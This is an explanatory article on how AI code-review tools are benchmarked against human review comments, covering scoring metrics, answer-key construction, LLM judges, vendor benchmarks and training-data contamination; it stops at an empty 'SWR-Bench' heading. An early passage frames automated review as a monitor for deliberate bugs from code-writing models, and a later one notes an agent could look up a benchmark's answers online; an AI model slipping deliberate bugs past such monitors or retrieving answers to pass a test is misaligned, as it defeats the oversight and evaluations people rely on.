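# Grading AI code review against human review comments

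## What is being graded: code review, findings and human comments

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a change to a program before it takes effect. AI systems now do part of this work by reading proposed changes and posting comments on them. To evaluate these systems, researchers and companies usually run them on old changes that people have already reviewed, then count how many of the human reviewers' points the system also raised. The human comments are an awkward answer key because reviewers miss real bugs and comment on trivia, and because two people rarely word the same complaint the same way.

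Grading AI code review matters more as AI writes more code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) found that AI at a large software company produces code faster than people can review it, and that developers who used AI for review did not report less trouble keeping up. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...*, reports a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said that their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey. OpenAI also has a safety reason to care about automated review. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe it as a "practical output monitor", one of several checks on what code-writing models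 produce, whether the bugs are accidental or deliberate. How much to rely on such a monitor depends on how many serious bugs it catches, and measuring that requires some kind of grading.

### From pull request to review comment

A programmer who wants to change a shared project normally works on a separate copy and then opens a *pull request*, which is a proposed set of changes with a title and a description. Others can review it before anyone merges it into the project. The pull request page shows the *diff*, which lists the lines the change removes (marked with a minus sign) and adds (marked with a plus sign). The diff groups these lines into blocks called *hunks*, with a few unchanged lines around the changes so that readers can find their place.

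Reviewers go through the diff file by file. On GitHub, a reviewer clicks on a line, types a comment, and can attach replacement code for the author to accept. As GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* explains, the reviewer then submits the comments together, marked Approve, Request changes, or Comment, which gives no verdict. The author revises and the reviewers look again. This may happen a few times before someone merges or abandons the pull request.

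Human review comments are often very short and depend heavily on context. A typical one is "This method should be private". Another is just "swallow?", by which the reviewer meant that the code catches an error and silently ignores it. Teams also use review to spread knowledge of the code and keep it readable, as Newman and colleagues note, so most comments are not about bugs. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the problems that reviewers had raised in 2,269 review tasks from GitHub. About two thirds concerned maintainability, such as naming, layout and structure, while 13% were logic errors and under 1% were security and privacy problems. On a separate severity scale, 22% were trivial and 0.9% critical. The sample contains only pull requests whose authors changed code in response to comments, so ignored comments are probably rarer in it than in everyday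 review.

An AI reviewer reads the same diff, often along with other material. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its commercial reviewer, describes several agents (language models that work through a task in steps) that read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. They also read instruction files in which a team can set its own rules. The system then checks each suspected problem against how the code behaves, merges duplicates, ranks the rest by severity and posts them as comments on particular lines, with a summary. Other reviewers see only the diff, which is faster, but Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer was stronger when it had access to the whole codebase and could run code.

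Each problem an AI reviewer reports is a *finding*. One sample finding from Anthropic points to line 142 of `session.ts`, has the severity label "Important", and reads "Token refresh races with logout, leaving stale sessions active". Anthropic's reviewer neither approves nor blocks the pull request.

### One change, one comment, two findings

Here is a small invented change to an online shop's code. The function refunds a customer through a payment company's system (the gateway) and then records the refund on the order.

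```diff
 def refund(order, amount):
-    gateway.refund(order.payment_id, amount)
+    for attempt in range(3):
+        try:
+            gateway.refund(order.payment_id, amount)
+            break
+        except TimeoutError:
+            log.warning("refund timed out, retrying")
     order.refunded += amount
     order.save()
```

The old version called the gateway once. If the gateway took too long to answer, the function stopped with an error and left the order as it was. The new version tries up to three times.

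A human reviewer comments on the line that calls the gateway: "What if the gateway did process the first call and only the response was slow? We'd pay the customer twice."

An AI reviewer, working from the same diff, posts two findings. The *duplicate-refund finding* reads: "Retrying this request without an idempotency key can issue duplicate refunds." An idempotency key is a label sent with a request so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat and ignore it. The *unpaid-refund finding* reads: "If all three attempts time out, the loop ends and the code still records the refund."

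Both findings are correct. The answer key for this pull request has one entry, the double payment, because that's the only problem the human reviewer wrote down. The duplicate-refund finding describes the same underlying problem, so it counts as a matched finding. The unpaid-refund finding is a valid extra finding because it describes a real bug that the pull request introduces and the answer key lacks.

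### Precision, recall and F1

Benchmarks turn such comparisons into scores with three standard measures. *Precision* is the share of a reviewer's findings that count as correct. *Recall* is the share of the answer key that the reviewer found. *F1* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an AI reviewer posts 8 findings on a set of pull requests whose answer key lists 5 issues, and 3 of the findings each match a different one of those issues. Precision is 3/8, or 37.5%. Recall is 3/5, or 60%. F1 is 2 × 0.375 × 0.6 / 0.975, or about 46%.

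F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so it is hard for a reviewer to score well by posting a large number of findings. A reviewer that posted 100 findings to catch all 5 issues would have 100% recall and 5% precision. The ordinary average of those is over 50%, but F1 is under 10%.

The simplest form of grading counts all 5 unmatched findings in the basic example against precision, whether they are false alarms or bugs that the human reviewers missed. In the refund example, the AI reviewer gets full recall but a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%, although neither of its findings is wrong.

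### Why human comments became the yardstick

AI-written code can be tested by running it, but code review has no equally simple test. As Kumar (2026) points out in *SWE-PRBench*, a reviewer judges someone else's work, and the right answers are spread across the judgments of experts rather than defined by tests that pass or fail.

Those judgments are at least easy to collect, because GitHub publishes the exact changes and the comments, with their authors and times, for every open-source pull request. Li, Duan and colleagues (2022) used this data in *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, gathering review comments from popular projects in nine programming languages. Their dataset, CodeReviewer, became a standard test of comment-writing models, and two of its conventions had important consequences. Where a hunk had drawn several comments, Li and colleagues kept only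 the earliest, so a model had only one human comment to match. For a companion task, predicting which changes need a comment, they labelled every change without a comment as correct.

To score a generated comment, they and others borrowed BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts runs of words shared with a human reference. For n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the n-word runs in the generated comment that also occur in the human one. Then

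BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for comments shorter than the reference. BLEU is cheap and gives the same answer every time. It also knows nothing about meaning. The duplicate-refund finding and the human comment it matches have no word in common, so BLEU gives it zero. The unpaid-refund finding, which concerns a different bug, at least shares "if", "the" and "and".

Real cases are just as odd. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches*, had people grade 5,164 generated comments and compared the grades with BLEU, here on a scale up to 100:

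| Human comment | Generated comment | BLEU | Human grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| We don't need super here | Unnecessary call to super | 17.53 | 4 (excellent) |
| why waste time whitelisting it? | why do you want to whitelist it at the end? | 12.88 | 4 (excellent) |
| swallow? | stringbuilder? | 70.71 | 1 (poor) |

The bottom row scores so well because half of each comment is a question mark. Over the whole set, BLEU had a correlation of only 0.22 with the human grades, where 1 would be perfect. BLEU also made the tools look nearly useless. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a literature survey, found BLEU scores between 1% and 12% for tools that offered a single comment, but about half of the comments seemed valid in studies where people inspected them.

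### CRScore and the second valid review

A better method of comparison can handle paraphrase, but it can't help when the model's review makes a valid point that differs from the human comment. *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a change added a check that compared the output of a function, `ToHexString()`, with a string of sixteen zeros. The human reviewer asked whether calling the function would slow the program down. The model's review said that the condition was odd and unlikely ever to be true. Both comments are reasonable, but the model's review scored 0.0458 out of a possible 1 on BLEU. Naik and colleagues call code review a "one-to-many problem" because a single diff has many valid reviews, and the dataset holds one of them.

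Their remedy was to do without the human comment. CRScore first builds a list of things that a review of the diff might reasonably address. A small language model writes claims about what the change does and what follows from it, and for some languages static analysers (tools that check code against fixed rules without running it) add likely flaws. Naik and colleagues call the entries pseudo-references. A second model then turns every pseudo-reference and every sentence of the review into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and CRScore treats a pair as related if the similarity of the two vectors exceeds a threshold of about 0.73. Three scores follow:

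- Conciseness is the share of the review's sentences that relate to some pseudo-reference. It plays the part of precision.
- Comprehensiveness is the share of pseudo-references that some sentence of the review covers, as recall would measure it.
- Relevance is the harmonic mean of the two, the counterpart of F1.

Two of the paper's authors rated reviews of 300 changes by hand. The correlation with their ratings was 0.54 for CRScore's relevance score, 0.000 for BLEU, and 0.61 for a judge built on GPT-4o, a much larger model. The ratings also cast doubt on the human comments. On a five-point scale for relevance, comments from the CodeReviewer dataset averaged 2.13, while reviews by GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, averaged 2.9. Some of that gap comes from the method, since the raters worked from a list of topics and a single pointed remark covers few of them. But GPT-3.5 also beat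 the human comments on conciseness, where a single pointed remark should do well.

About 17% of CRScore's model-written claims were wrong or impossible to verify. The metric also tends to underrate short questions such as "Why do we need these imports" and to overrate reviews that quote code. A more fundamental problem is that it measures similarity of topic rather than accuracy, so a sentence on the right subject can pass the threshold even if it gets the facts backwards.

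### What a grader has to decide

Many later benchmarks went back to human comments but changed how they compare generated comments with them. They use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. In the version Zheng and colleagues tested, the judge receives a generated comment and one known defect, and outputs yes or no for whether the comment identifies that defect. Its verdicts agreed with those of human graders far more than BLEU scores did (0.73 versus 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement).

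A grader first has to decide whether a finding matches an entry in the answer key. The duplicate-refund finding fairly clearly does, though a strict grader could object that the human reviewer asked a question and never mentioned a key.

If a finding matches nothing in the answer key, the grader still has to determine whether it is true. The unpaid-refund finding is true, but a finding that the new loop might retry forever would be an invented issue, because `range(3)` stops it after three passes. The answer key contains neither, so a person or a model has to check the code to tell them apart.

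Correct findings also differ in how much they matter. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) includes a comment on Django, a framework for building websites, warning that the new code would not run on versions of Python older than 2.7. The warning is accurate about Python, but it was labelled "Noise". Similarly, the refund change logs "retrying" after the third timeout but does not retry. A reviewer could correctly report this, and a plain count of correct findings would give it the same weight as a report that the code pays a customer twice.

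## Turning human review comments into an answer key

A grader needs an answer key, and the raw comments on a pull request make a poor one. Many contain no request, some repeat each other, and a few concern problems that were in the code long before the change. Benchmark builders have to turn these comments into a list of issues that another person or a model can check. The choices they make in doing so can change a tool's score severalfold.

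### How noisy the raw comments are

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Too Noisy To Learn*, read a random sample of 270 comments from CodeReviewer, a dataset that Li and colleagues had already run through filters meant to remove noise. A comment counted as valid if it clearly pointed out a problem and said what to do about it, and as noisy if it asked for no specific change or was too vague to understand. By that standard, 172 of the 270 comments (64%) were valid, as were 223 of 371 (60%) in a second sample from the dataset's test set. An earlier manual check, *Code Review Automation* (2024), had put the noise in mined review data at about 25%.

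A comment classed as valid can still be trivial. One such comment proposes a shorter way to write a line that builds a list, while "Why do we have this flag?" is classed as noisy. So 64% is not the share of comments that identify bugs.

The definition also excludes some comments that matter. The human comment in the refund example is a question and doesn't tell the author what to do, so a strict annotator would call it noise, even though it describes a bug that pays customers twice. Liu and colleagues found such judgments hard. When two of them labelled the same 50 comments, their Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.57. It rose to 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements.

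They also tried to automate the filtering. GPT-3.5 produced the cleanest set, in which 85% of the comments were valid, but it kept only 74 of the 270 comments and discarded nearly two thirds of the valid ones. That loss is acceptable for training data, and models trained on the smaller, cleaner set wrote better comments. It matters more in an answer key, because a tool gets no credit for finding an issue that the filter removed. Llama 3 kept 85% of the valid comments, but a quarter of what it kept was noise.

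Both models are old now. More recently, *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (Centellas-Claros, 2026) looked at a subtler kind of noise, in which a comment and the code paired with it in the dataset don't give a model enough to learn from. Even when given a taxonomy of these mismatches, a language model had trouble detecting many of them.

### From a comment thread to a checkable issue

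Suppose that the refund change had drawn six comments from two reviewers. A benchmark builder might treat them like this:

| Raw comment | Treatment |
|---|---|
| "Nice, these timeouts were driving me mad." | Drop: praise |
| "Why three attempts and not five?" | Drop: a question that points to no problem |
| "nit: I'd call this `tries`" | Drop: style |
| "What if the gateway did process the first call and only the response was slow? We'd pay the customer twice." | Keep and restate |
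| "Is this call even safe to repeat?" | Merge with the comment above |
| "Nothing stops `amount` from being more than the customer paid." | Drop: true, but the old version had the same gap |

Six comments become one entry, which might read: "If the gateway processes a refund but responds too late, the retry refunds the customer a second time."

*Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) describes how LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI agents, went through much the same process for its ReviewBench benchmark. The team started with comments that trusted reviewers had left on merged pull requests for LangSmith, one of the company's products. It had hoped to use them directly, but too many were questions or nits (very minor complaints). So a language model flagged the weak candidates, and people then reviewed every remaining comment. They kept a comment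 only if it identified a real issue that the change had introduced and was specific enough for a judge to check.

Merging duplicates affects recall. If the key listed the double payment twice, a reviewer that reported it once might get credit for one entry and a miss for the other, which would lower its recall to 50%.

Researchers now use language models to rewrite review comments in bulk. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) did this to the largest public review dataset, and a model produced more accurate fixes from the rewritten comments. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, with clarity, conciseness and civility among its criteria. A clearer comment is easier to match, but the rewriter can also add something the reviewer didn't say. If the refund entry said "missing idempotency key", a judge might reject a finding that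 correctly described the double payment but proposed a different fix.

Someone has to compare the old code with the new to confirm that the change introduced the issue. The last comment in the table describes a real bug, but it has nothing to do with the retry loop, because the refund function had never checked the amount against what the customer had paid. Someone should also check that the reviewer was right. The delivery company DoorDash had engineers label candidate findings on their own pull requests and found the labels "frequently wrong".

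### How LangChain scores a review

LangChain's benchmark has 59 tasks and 64 issues. One issue is a database query that fetched and deleted a record by its ID without checking which customer the record belonged to. In another, developers had moved part of an interface to a new implementation and lost a filter that the old one applied. An agent has to know the project's safety rule to find the first issue and read the old implementation to find the second, because neither is apparent from the changed lines alone.

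The agent gets a frozen copy of the pull request and can search the whole repository. It submits a list of findings, each with a location, a title and an explanation. An LLM judge then computes coverage and precision. Coverage (recall) is the share of the 64 issues for which the agent identified the same underlying problem in the same code path. Precision is the share of the agent's findings that are correct, whether or not they appear in the key. The headline score is the F1 of coverage and precision.

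Under this rule an incomplete key can't hurt precision. The AI reviewer in the refund example, which got an F1 of 67% from the simplest form of grading, would get 100% here, since both of its findings are correct and one of them covers the only entry in the key. Recall still depends entirely on the key. A reviewer that posted only the unpaid-refund finding would have a precision of 100%, because the bug is real, but a recall of zero, because the bug isn't in the key. Its F1 would therefore be zero.

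The best runs recovered about 30% of the issues, although most of what the agents reported was valid. Part of the gap comes from the minimal instructions Hollon gave every model. Luna, a model that had done badly, ran on 20 of the tasks at high reasoning effort and with more detailed instructions to work out what the change did, trace what depended on that behaviour and check its findings against callers and tests. It scored 0.32, ahead of Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 with the original instructions.

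The key also has only 64 issues, so a recall of 30% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is too wide to separate models of similar strength. It covers only what LangChain's trusted reviewers happened to raise about LangChain's code. That suits a company choosing a reviewer for its own use, but it is a weaker basis for claims about code review in general.

### What reviewers never wrote down

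Cleaning an answer key can remove bad comments but can't add bugs that no reviewer mentioned. Reviewers probably leave a lot out. *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), a study by Reviewsaur, which sells a review tool, covered 77,949 merged pull requests and found that 62% of approvals had no text. Only one pull request in 23 received a formal request for changes. Some of those approvals must have followed a careful reading of good code, but a benchmark builder can't tell which.

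*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Nanjing University, Alibaba and Southern Cross University, gives a more direct measure. It uses 200 pull requests from 50 popular repositories in ten programming languages. Each pull request had to have more than two comments on particular lines, at least one of which had led the author to change the code, so people had reviewed these changes with some care. A language model extracted the confirmed defects from the discussion threads, which gave 391 entries based on human comments.

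The next step was to find problems the human reviewers had missed. Six language models reviewed the same pull requests through two systems. Eighty software engineers, each with at least two years' experience, then examined 2,145 machine-written comments. At least two people checked each comment, and a six-member team settled disagreements. The finished key has 1,505 entries, of which 1,114 came from the models. The human comments therefore account for only 26% of the problems in the key, even though the pull requests were selected because they had been discussed.

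A reviewer's score depends on how many issues the key includes. If the unpaid refund is added to the refund example's key, a reviewer that reported only the double payment drops from 100% recall to 50%. On the full AACR-Bench key, a GPT-5.2 setup had the highest recall, 47%, but only 7% of its comments matched an entry. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running as an agent that could explore the repository, had 40% precision but found only 10% of the issues. Its F1 of 16% was still the best in the study. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even this key is incomplete, so some of the unmatched comments may be right.

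GitHub's ReviewBench, released in October 2026 and unrelated to LangChain's benchmark of the same name, also takes its answer key from more than one source. In *ReviewBench*, Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026) describe it as using representative pull requests and "multi-source ground truth". A representative sample is bound to include changes that nobody discussed, and human comments alone would give an empty key for those.

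### When a tested tool helps to write the key

Once AI findings enter the key, a tool can be graded against its own findings. Suppose a pull request has ten bugs. AI reviewer A finds bugs 1 to 5, AI reviewer B finds bugs 4 to 8, and a human has commented on bug 9. The two AI reviewers are equally good, since each finds half of the bugs. If the benchmark builder makes the key from A's findings and the human comment, the key contains six bugs (1 to 5 and 9). A then has a recall of 5/6, or 83%, and B has a recall of 2/6, or 33%.

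Having experts verify the entries doesn't solve this. Every entry in the example is a real bug, so the key would pass any accuracy check. The bias comes from which real bugs are on the list, so a benchmark can have a high validation rate and still favour whichever tool supplied most of the entries.

One remedy is to collect findings from several tools and score each tool only on entries that some other source also found. If B's findings are added to the key as well, A is scored on bugs 4 to 9 and B on bugs 1 to 5 and 9. Each finds two of six, so they tie again. The drawbacks are that the tools that contribute the most findings are scored on a smaller key, and no two tools are scored on quite the same entries. The method also breaks down when two sources are products running on the same underlying model, since they will tend to report the same things.

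AACR-Bench has a version of this problem. All five models that Zhang and colleagues tested were among the six that helped write the key, and Claude Code, the agent system in the test, was also one of the two systems that generated the candidate comments. This puts models and systems that didn't contribute at a disadvantage. Oddly, the contributors still didn't get high scores. One reason may be that a model reports different problems each time it reviews the same change, so a single run can't easily cover a key pooled from many runs.

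The question matters commercially to GitHub because the company uses its benchmark to design its product. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* that GitHub used ReviewBench and live experiments to develop three tiers of Copilot review. At a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in ReviewBench's 219 pull requests, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. Comparing two of GitHub's own setups is safer than comparing Copilot with a rival, but if AI reviewers supplied part of the answer key, the key could still favour whichever setup most resembles them.

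### Planting bugs and tracing them back

Some benchmark builders don't use human comments. Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, plants the bugs itself and describes the process in *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review*. The company started with merged pull requests from open-source projects, excluding any that had needed a quick fix afterwards. It compiled each project's coding rules and checked that the pull requests followed them. A language model then rewrote each change to break some of the rules while still working, and a later stage added one to three functional bugs to each change, such as a logic error or an unreleased resource. A final check added any problems it found that had not been planted. The finished benchmark has 100 pull requests with 580 issues.

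This method is appealing because the builder knows what is wrong and where, and can repeat the process on any codebase, including private ones. But the bugs a model writes may differ from those programmers write. The mix of issues is also unusual. Each pull request has at most three functional bugs, so at least 280 of the 580 issues must be rule violations or problems from the final check. The answer key is also complete only if that final check caught everything. Qodo counts any comment outside the key as a false positive, so a tool that finds an old bug in the original pull request loses precision for it.

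Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* describes how Greptile, a competitor, started from 50 historical bug fixes in five repositories. Greptile traced each fix to the change that had introduced the bug, then tested whether AI reviewers would have caught the bug in that change. The bugs are certainly real, because someone had to fix them. They also got past whatever review the change received, so an answer key based on the original comments would probably lack them.

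The drawback is that each pull request has exactly one known bug. Other problems in the change don't count, including bugs no one has noticed yet. And since Greptile's measure is the share of known bugs caught, false alarms don't lower a tool's score.

### One tool, three scores

Greptile reported that its own tool caught 82% of the bugs. Augment Code, another vendor, then built on the same data and wrote in *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on real world PRs* that many of the pull requests contained several meaningful issues missing from the original key. Its staff went through each pull request by hand, added issues, checked them against the tools' output and adjusted the severity labels. Greptile scored 45% in Augment's test.

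*Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* (Jai, 2026) found that every company that had published a benchmark by February 2026 came first in its own. It argues that this needn't involve bad faith. Designing a benchmark takes dozens of small decisions, such as which repositories to use and how to score a partial match, and vendors make them with the same ideas of what matters that shaped their products. Jai works for DeepSource, which also sells a code reviewer, and the article acknowledges the conflict of interest. DeepSource also came first in its own benchmark, which tested tools on 165 known security vulnerabilities.

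| Who ran the test | What was in the key | Greptile's score | The tester's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile | One traced bug in each of 50 pull requests | 82% of bugs caught | 82% |
| Augment Code | The same set with more issues added | 45% | 59% |
| DeepSource | 165 security vulnerabilities | 68.6% F1 | 84.5% F1 |

The drop from 82% to 45% is less damning than it sounds, because the two numbers probably measure different things. Greptile's figure is recall, while a later survey, Atlas' *Evaluation Rubrics and Benchmarks for AI Code Review* (2026), lists the 45% as an F-score, which also accounts for false alarms. A tool with 82% recall and 31% precision would have an F1 of 45%, so both results could be true of the same reviews. The bugs Augment added to the answer key can also lower recall. A reviewer that catches the traced bug but misses two that Augment added goes from 100% recall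 on that pull request to 33%.

The sample is also small. A score of 82% on 50 bugs means 41 catches, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 90%. Jai recommends scepticism about any test with fewer than 100 entries. He also asks vendors to use real bugs, publish the data, hide the tools' names from the judge and let an outsider run the test. According to Jai, Qodo published the pull requests and the tools' reviews but not the list of planted bugs, which is needed to recompute a score. DeepSource hid the names and published its results, but no outsider had repeated the test.

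### Synthetic bugs and real pull requests

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five language models on artificial and real code changes and found much lower scores on the real ones. They made 100 artificial samples by applying 13 kinds of mutation, such as removing a check for missing values, to eight code templates. They also collected 50 real pull requests that fixed bugs in well-known projects. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.847 on the artificial samples and 0.066 on the real ones, where two of the others scored below 0.01.

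They conclude that tests on artificial bugs can overstate ability by a factor of 12. The artificial bugs were surely easier, since they were of familiar kinds and sat in diffs with a median length of five lines, against 117 for the real pull requests. But the answer keys were also made very differently. For the artificial samples, the program that planted the bug recorded exactly what it had done. For the real ones, a script marked each block of code that the fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, and no person checked the entries, although real fixes also contain reformatting and unrelated tidying.

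There may be a worse problem, because these pull requests fixed the bugs and the paper describes no step that recovers the changes that caused them. If the models saw the pull requests as merged, they got credit for reporting bugs that those pull requests fixed, so a competent reviewer would score close to zero.

In the same paper, Kumar and colleagues also ran Haiku on a benchmark from the company Martian, which has 50 real pull requests and 136 human-curated comments. Haiku's F1 was 0.364, more than five times its score on the automatically extracted key. The pull requests and the judge also differed, so the key can't account for the whole change. Still, the drop in score from artificial to real code looks much smaller when people have curated the answer key.

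Kumar and colleagues call diff size the best predictor of failure, with Haiku's F1 falling from 0.657 on diffs under 10 lines to 0.043 on those over 150. But they can't separate the effect of size from that of source, because no artificial diff was longer than 40 lines and they accepted no real diff shorter than 20. Every diff in the smallest group was therefore artificial, and every one in the largest was real.

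The ranking of models was more consistent than the scores. Haiku beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the artificial samples, the real pull requests and Martian's benchmark. A flawed answer key may still show which of two models is better, even when the scores mean little.

### Answers that the model may have seen

Most of these benchmarks use public pull requests, and language models train on public code. A model's training data may include the pull request, the human comments that became the answer key, and the later version of the file with the bug fixed. The model could then reproduce the problem from its training data instead of detecting it in the code. An agent with internet access could open the original pull request page.

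There is little direct evidence of memorization in code review. The best numbers come from SWE-bench, a test in which models repair reported bugs in public projects. Atlas cites a study in which models could name the faulty file from the bug report alone, without seeing the code, up to 76% of the time. On repositories outside the benchmark, the figure was below 53%. In *Your AI code reviewer may have already seen the answers*, Harloff (2026) points out that AI security review is usually tested on deliberately vulnerable programs that have been public for years, and cites a private test in which recall on unseen bugs was as low as 32.5%. Harloff co-founded a security company, and unseen bugs may also be harder to find, so the low recall may not be entirely due to the models not having seen the bugs before.

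Planted bugs offer partial protection because no model has seen them before, but a model may remember the original pull request and notice what differs. A private codebase like LangChain's is safer, but outsiders can't check the answer key. Martian's *code review benchmark* has a fixed set of 50 pull requests and a continuously updated online set, which tests tools on changes too recent to be in their training data. New pull requests are of little use for Greptile's method, however, because people can take months to find and fix the bugs in them.

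## Deciding whether a finding matches a human comment

Most benchmarks now use an LLM judge to decide whether a finding matches an entry in the answer key. The bookkeeping around the judge's verdict can change a score as much as the verdict itself.

### The matching procedure

For a single pull request, the full procedure looks like this, though some benchmarks skip a step:

1. Split the review into findings that each describe one problem.
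2. Merge findings that repeat each other.
3. Pair every finding with every entry in the answer key.
4. For each pair, ask the judge whether the two describe the same problem, and accept only yes or no.
5. Assign the matches one to one, so that no finding gets credit for two entries and no entry counts twice.
6. Count the matched findings, the unmatched findings and the entries without a match.

Adding up these counts over all the pull requests gives precision and recall.

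Martian's *Code Review Bench* is a useful example because the company publishes its code, its answer key and its judge prompts. Its fixed set of 50 pull requests comes from five large open-source projects, each in a different programming language: Sentry, Grafana, Cal.com, Discourse and Keycloak. One script extracts the individual issues from each tool's review, another groups the duplicates, and a third runs the judge. The judge has to answer the question "do these describe the same underlying issue?" Different wording is fine as long as the substance is the same. Martian has used three judge models and stores the results for each separately, because they can score the same review differently. (In its live benchmark, the key consists instead of the fixes that authors made after a review.)

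The duplicates mostly come from summaries, because many AI reviewers comment on particular lines and then repeat the main points at the top of the page. Suppose the AI reviewer in the refund example posts its two findings and then mentions the double payment again in a summary. If the repeat counts as an unmatched finding, precision is 1/3 and F1 is 50%. If it counts as another match, precision is 2/3 and F1 is 80%. Merging the repeat with the original gives a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 67%, the same as without the summary. Qodo collects only the comments on particular lines for its benchmark. That avoids most of the repetition, but a tool that describes a bug only in its summary gets no credit for it.

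A splitter can divide a review into too few findings or too many. The sentence "Retrying can pay the customer twice, and after three timeouts the code records a refund that never happened" contains two findings. If the human comment mentions only the double payment and the splitter keeps the sentence whole, the whole sentence counts as a match, and precision is 100% instead of 50%. "Retrying can pay the customer twice. Send an idempotency key" is one finding, a problem and its fix. If the splitter separates them, the fix may count as an unmatched finding.

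One-to-one assignment limits how much credit a vague finding can earn. Suppose the key lists three different bugs in how a file handles errors, and the whole review reads "Error handling in this file needs work." A generous judge might match that comment to all three entries, which would give the review perfect precision and recall. With one-to-one assignment, the review gets one match and a recall of 33%. That's still too much credit, but the remaining error comes from the judge accepting such a vague comment as a match.

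The way findings are assigned to entries can also change the number of matches. Suppose finding A fits entries 1 and 2, while finding B fits only entry 1. A program that gives A the first entry it fits will leave B unmatched and report one match. Giving entry 2 to A and entry 1 to B yields two. This is the maximum bipartite matching problem, which a computer can solve exactly in almost no time for lists this short.

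Even when matches are counted carefully, recall depends on which version of the answer key is used. When Kumar and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on Martian's 50 pull requests, the key had 136 entries. Haiku posted 172 findings, of which 56 matched, so its recall was 41%. Qodo reports that the same key has 173 entries. With that many entries, the same 56 matches would give a recall of 32%, unless Haiku had also found some of the additional entries.

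### Right line, wrong reason

One finding on the refund change reads, "Don't retry here, because `amount` could change between attempts." Nothing in the loop changes `amount`, so the issue is invented. But a judge that matches by topic could easily accept the finding, because it concerns the same retry on the same line as the human comment.

Whether the finding about `amount` counts as a hit can depend on the wording of the prompt. Under the standard prompt in *CR-Bench-v2*, a comment is a hit if it "identifies or relates to the same issue" as the known bug, and this finding arguably relates to it. A stricter version requires the same defect, edge case, incorrect behaviour or logical flaw.

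Rules based on location have more trouble with such cases than judges do. To save money, Kumar and colleagues used a judge only for unclear cases. A finding automatically counted as a match if it named the same file as an entry, was within five lines of it and had a compatible type (for example, "bug" was compatible with "logic"). A finding in a file without any entries counted as a false positive. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decided the rest and could award half a match. The automatic rules settled about 70% of cases without comparing the descriptions.

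In the refund example, every line of the function is within five lines of the human comment, so the unpaid-refund finding would automatically match the double payment. The false claim that the loop might retry forever would also match.

This could also have inflated the scores that Kumar and colleagues reported for artificial bugs, which were more than ten times as high as those for real pull requests. At least half of the artificial diffs had five lines or fewer. In a diff that short, any finding of a compatible type is close enough to the planted bug to count as a match, even if it describes a different problem.

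### Four meanings of "the same"

Benchmarks differ in what a finding must have in common with a human comment to count as a match. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a pair of comments that shows the difference. A change to PostHog, an analytics product, added a setting that stores a list of column names in at most 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit, because somebody might enter three 60-character column names and run out of space. Claude Code warned that the limit might cut off very long names or make saving fail. It suggested raising the limit to 400, as in a similar setting, or documenting it.

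| What has to be the same | Does the pair match? |
|---|---|
| Location | Yes, both comments are about the same line |
| Underlying problem | Probably, since both say the limit is too short |
| Underlying problem and code path | Probably, since both problems arise when the program saves this setting |
| Fix | No, because one comment removes the limit and the other raises or documents it |

In Django, the framework PostHog uses, the limit in this code applies to each name separately, so three 60-character names would fit. The human reviewer proposed a good fix but gave a mistaken example, while Claude Code correctly described the danger as a single long name. A strict judge could call these different problems, but the LLM judge that Zhang, Ruan and colleagues tried accepted them as a match.

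Location is easy to check, and the check gives the same answer every time. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), a set of 601 Python review tasks, uses it alongside text overlap and an LLM judge. A location check alone accepts the wrong-reason findings described above, and it can also reject good findings, because a complaint about the design of a change may not belong to any particular line.

The code path matters when the same mistake occurs more than once. Suppose a pull request had two unsafe queries like the one in LangChain's benchmark, and the human had commented on only one. A finding about the other would describe the same kind of mistake but a different bug, and fixing it would leave the query the human commented on unsafe. LangChain's criterion rules out this match, but a judge with a looser prompt might allow it.

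Zhang, Ruan and colleagues argue for taking the fix into account. They consider a limit of 400 a trivial mitigation that leaves the root problem in place. That is a fair criticism of this comment, but many bugs have several good fixes. The code could avoid the double refund by sending an idempotency key, checking the refund's status before retrying, or not retrying at all. Identifying the bug is most of a reviewer's job, even if the author chooses another fix. For a test of whether AI reviewers find bugs, the best criterion is probably whether the finding identifies the same underlying problem in the same code path.

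### SWR-Bench

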